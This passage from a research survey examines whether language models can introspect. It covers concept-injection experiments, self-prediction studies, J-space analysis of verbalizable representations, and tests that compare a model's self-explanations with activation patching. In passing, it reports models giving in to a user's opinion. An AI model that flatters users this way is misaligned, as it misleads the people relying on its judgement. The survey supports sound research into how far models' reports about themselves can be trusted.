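The factor $\alpha$ sets the strength of the injection. The model reads in the prompt that the experimenter injects a "thought" in half of the trials, and must then say whether it detects one and what it is about. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. According to an online summary of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, the strongest model both detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials.

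A model's naming the injected concept is weak evidence on its own, because adding a vector for "bread" makes the model more likely to write "bread" whatever the question. Whether the model detects the injection is more informative, because the vector has no direct connection to the idea of an injection.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two large open-weight models with 821 concepts. The table gives the rates at the best layer for each measure, leaving out incoherent answers:

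| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Detected an injection | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the right concept | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| Claimed a detection without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

With only 30 control runs, zero false alarms is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 10%, though that is far below 53.9%.

When Qwen named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 75% of the time. If it had partial access to the concept, its wrong answers should have been related to the correct concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual but can't reliably identify it, and then fill in a likely answer. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's work on people who confidently give wrong reasons for their own behaviour.

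Even the detections are partly suspect. At one of the layers and strengths where Qwen did well, it also claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of trials and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16%. It claimed to detect its own injected thought more often than it made either of these claims, so it has some real sensitivity to injection. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found no such sensitivity in the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Injection made that model more likely to say it detected a thought, but it increased yes answers just as much on questions like whether humans can breathe underwater.

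*Latent Introspection* (2026) tests the version of injection closest to reading a log. It injects a concept while the model processes earlier text and removes the injection before the question, so only the cached keys and values can carry the concept. With a plain question, this raised the probability of a "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. But the model's output probabilities contained up to 1.66 bits of information about which concept was injected, enough to narrow a set of equally likely concepts to about a third. The written answer can therefore omit information that reached the output layer.

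Training also affects this ability. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found that detection is strongest when a model answers as the assistant it became in post-training. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) taught a 7-billion-parameter model to report injected concepts. But noticing a strong injected vector is much easier than describing ordinary reading, where nothing unusual happens.

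### Predicting one's own behaviour

A model might also know how it tends to behave without knowing why. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character. The models did this better than other models trained on the same answers. A model could do this by silently working out its answer and then describing it, which would give it access to the answer but not to the process that produced it. In line with this, the models failed to predict properties of long responses. They also had no advantage in predicting when they would give in to a user's opinion.

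Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, used a stricter comparison and no extra training. For pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, they measured which one each of 21 open-weight models gave the higher probability, then asked the model which was better English. Both methods were usually right, but the agreement between them was weak, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25. This measure compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

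$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

For example, if each method is right 80% of the time, they would agree on 68% of pairs by chance, and a kappa of 0.25 would correspond to only 76% agreement.

Song and colleagues then found that a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model, such as the same model trained from a different random start. The answers reflected knowledge that similar models share, and there was no sign that a model could consult its own probabilities. This result concerns what a model prefers, which should be easier to report than how it read a passage.

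### Representations that can become words

Why some internal information is easier to report than the rest is the subject of Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for directions in Claude's hidden states that dispose it to produce a particular word, now or later. For each layer $\ell$, they computed

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t,$$

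the average effect of a small change at position $t$ on the final hidden states at that position and later ones, over a thousand texts. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the model's output matrix gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Typically about 25 of these directions are active at once, and together they account for less than a tenth of the variance. Gurnee and colleagues call the part of the hidden state that they describe the J-space.

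In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 thought of a sport or a country and then named it. The researchers split each concept's vector into its J-space part, which held only 6 to 7% of the variance, and the rest. When they swapped the J-space part for that of another item, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest at the same strength. Some difference was expected because the method selects directions that affect the output, but the rest of the vector had surprisingly little effect.

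A model's report about a text can be correct and still come from a representation that the model didn't use to process the text. To continue a text with lines of a fixed width, for example, a model has to track how long each line is. While Sonnet 4.5 did this, no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the model correctly answered 46. Replacing the forties with the sixties in the J-space changed this answer to 65 but left the line breaks where they were.

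Asking a model about its reading can also change what it represents. As a model read a passage, the label "adjective" appeared in the J-space if the model had first been asked for the next word's part of speech, but not if it had only been asked to predict the word. Telling a model in advance to monitor how it reads a log may therefore change how it reads the log. A question asked after the log can't have this effect, because the causal mask prevents later tokens from influencing how earlier ones are processed.

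Suppressing the J-space brought performance on two-step reasoning close to zero but hardly affected extracting answers from a passage, the tested task most like finding a status code. This suggests that a model can find `504` without relying much on representations it can report. However, the researchers did not suppress the directions for the ten tokens the model was most likely to write next. Those probably included the start of the answer, so extraction may depend on the J-space more than this result indicates.

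Some reports clearly depend on internal states. Gurnee and colleagues injected concepts while the model read the user's message, and it later named them in 54% of trials. This fell to 9% when they disabled the 1% of middle-layer attention heads that best relay J-space content between positions, but disabling random heads did not lower it. The researchers apparently wrote the model's claim to have detected a concept, so the result is evidence about naming a concept, not about noticing it. All of this comes from Anthropic's study of its own models. *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, reproduces only a small example on an open model.

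### Word assembly and retrieval

In Sonnet 4.5, the J-space is almost empty in the first third of the layers. Llama 2 7B has joined the tokens of even six-token words about a fifth of the way through its layers. If Claude does this at a similar depth, it finishes joining the tokens before anything it can report appears in the J-space. It could then report the finished word, but it would have to rely on what it has learned about tokenisers to describe how it joined the pieces. This explanation is plausible but not established, because Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail to read the early layers.

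Retrieval by attention heads is also hard to report, in this case because the KV cache doesn't keep queries or attention weights. Once the model has written `504`, it can't look up which positions a head attended to in producing it. It can only use traces that the head left in the hidden states, or reread the log. Rereading lets the model say truthfully that the code came from the last record, but it can't establish whether a head copied the code from its original tokens or from a summary at the newline.

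The J-space method reads out a list of single-token words without showing how they belong together, so it couldn't reveal whether the model had linked `db-7` to `504`. Attention has a similar limitation as evidence about models that describe images. *Gaze Heads* (2026) found that, in some of these models, redirecting 100 attention heads to a different part of the image changes which part the model describes. But *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) found that these heads handle only the reading step. Mostly different heads bind the information together, and attention to the described region doesn't reveal them.

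### Comparing an account with a patch

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, compared models' explanations directly with the results of activation patching. They took a sentence like "Paris is the capital of", replaced some of its hidden states with those from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether Qwen3-8B's next word changed and to what. A model then had to predict this result. In a second task, it had to predict how removing a hint from a multiple-choice question would change Qwen's answer. The table gives the share of predictions that were completely right:

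| Model predicting Qwen3-8B's behaviour | Patching | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, without training | 5.0% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the task | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the task | 54.1% | 58.1% |

The first row is the closest to asking an ordinary model how it works, and the predictions are very poor. Without training, Qwen predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, but removing it changed the answer in roughly half.

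Li and colleagues interpret the gap between the trained models as privileged access to one's own internals, but similarity between models may explain much of the gap. In the patching task, the explaining model received the replacement vector as part of its input, and Qwen could read its own vectors without a learned translation. In a related task on describing the features of Llama-3.1-8B, the older Llama-3-8B did as well as Llama-3.1-8B. In the hint task, Qwen could also have worked out its own answer without the hint. The results show that models can learn to predict interventions on their own states, but a model trained this way is more like a measuring instrument than a chatbot describing how it reads.

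A similar test for tool output could reuse the two patches that would distinguish newline summaries from direct copying, taking the patched values from a log that names db-9 instead of db-7. After the model answers, the experimenter would ask it whether each patch would change its answer, then apply each one and compare the results with the model's predictions.

The test needs a balanced set of logs, in which patching the newline changes the answer about half the time. If it changed the answer in only 10% of them, a model could be right 90% of the time by always predicting no change, without using any information about its own processing. The test also needs a second model, for comparison, that predicts the same outcomes from the text alone. A stronger version would block one of the two routes before the model answers. If the model described its reading the same way whichever route was open,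 the description wouldn't reflect which route it used.

Nobody seems to have published such a test on a log or any other tool output. The experiments by Li and colleagues come closest, but they used short factual sentences and multiple-choice questions.
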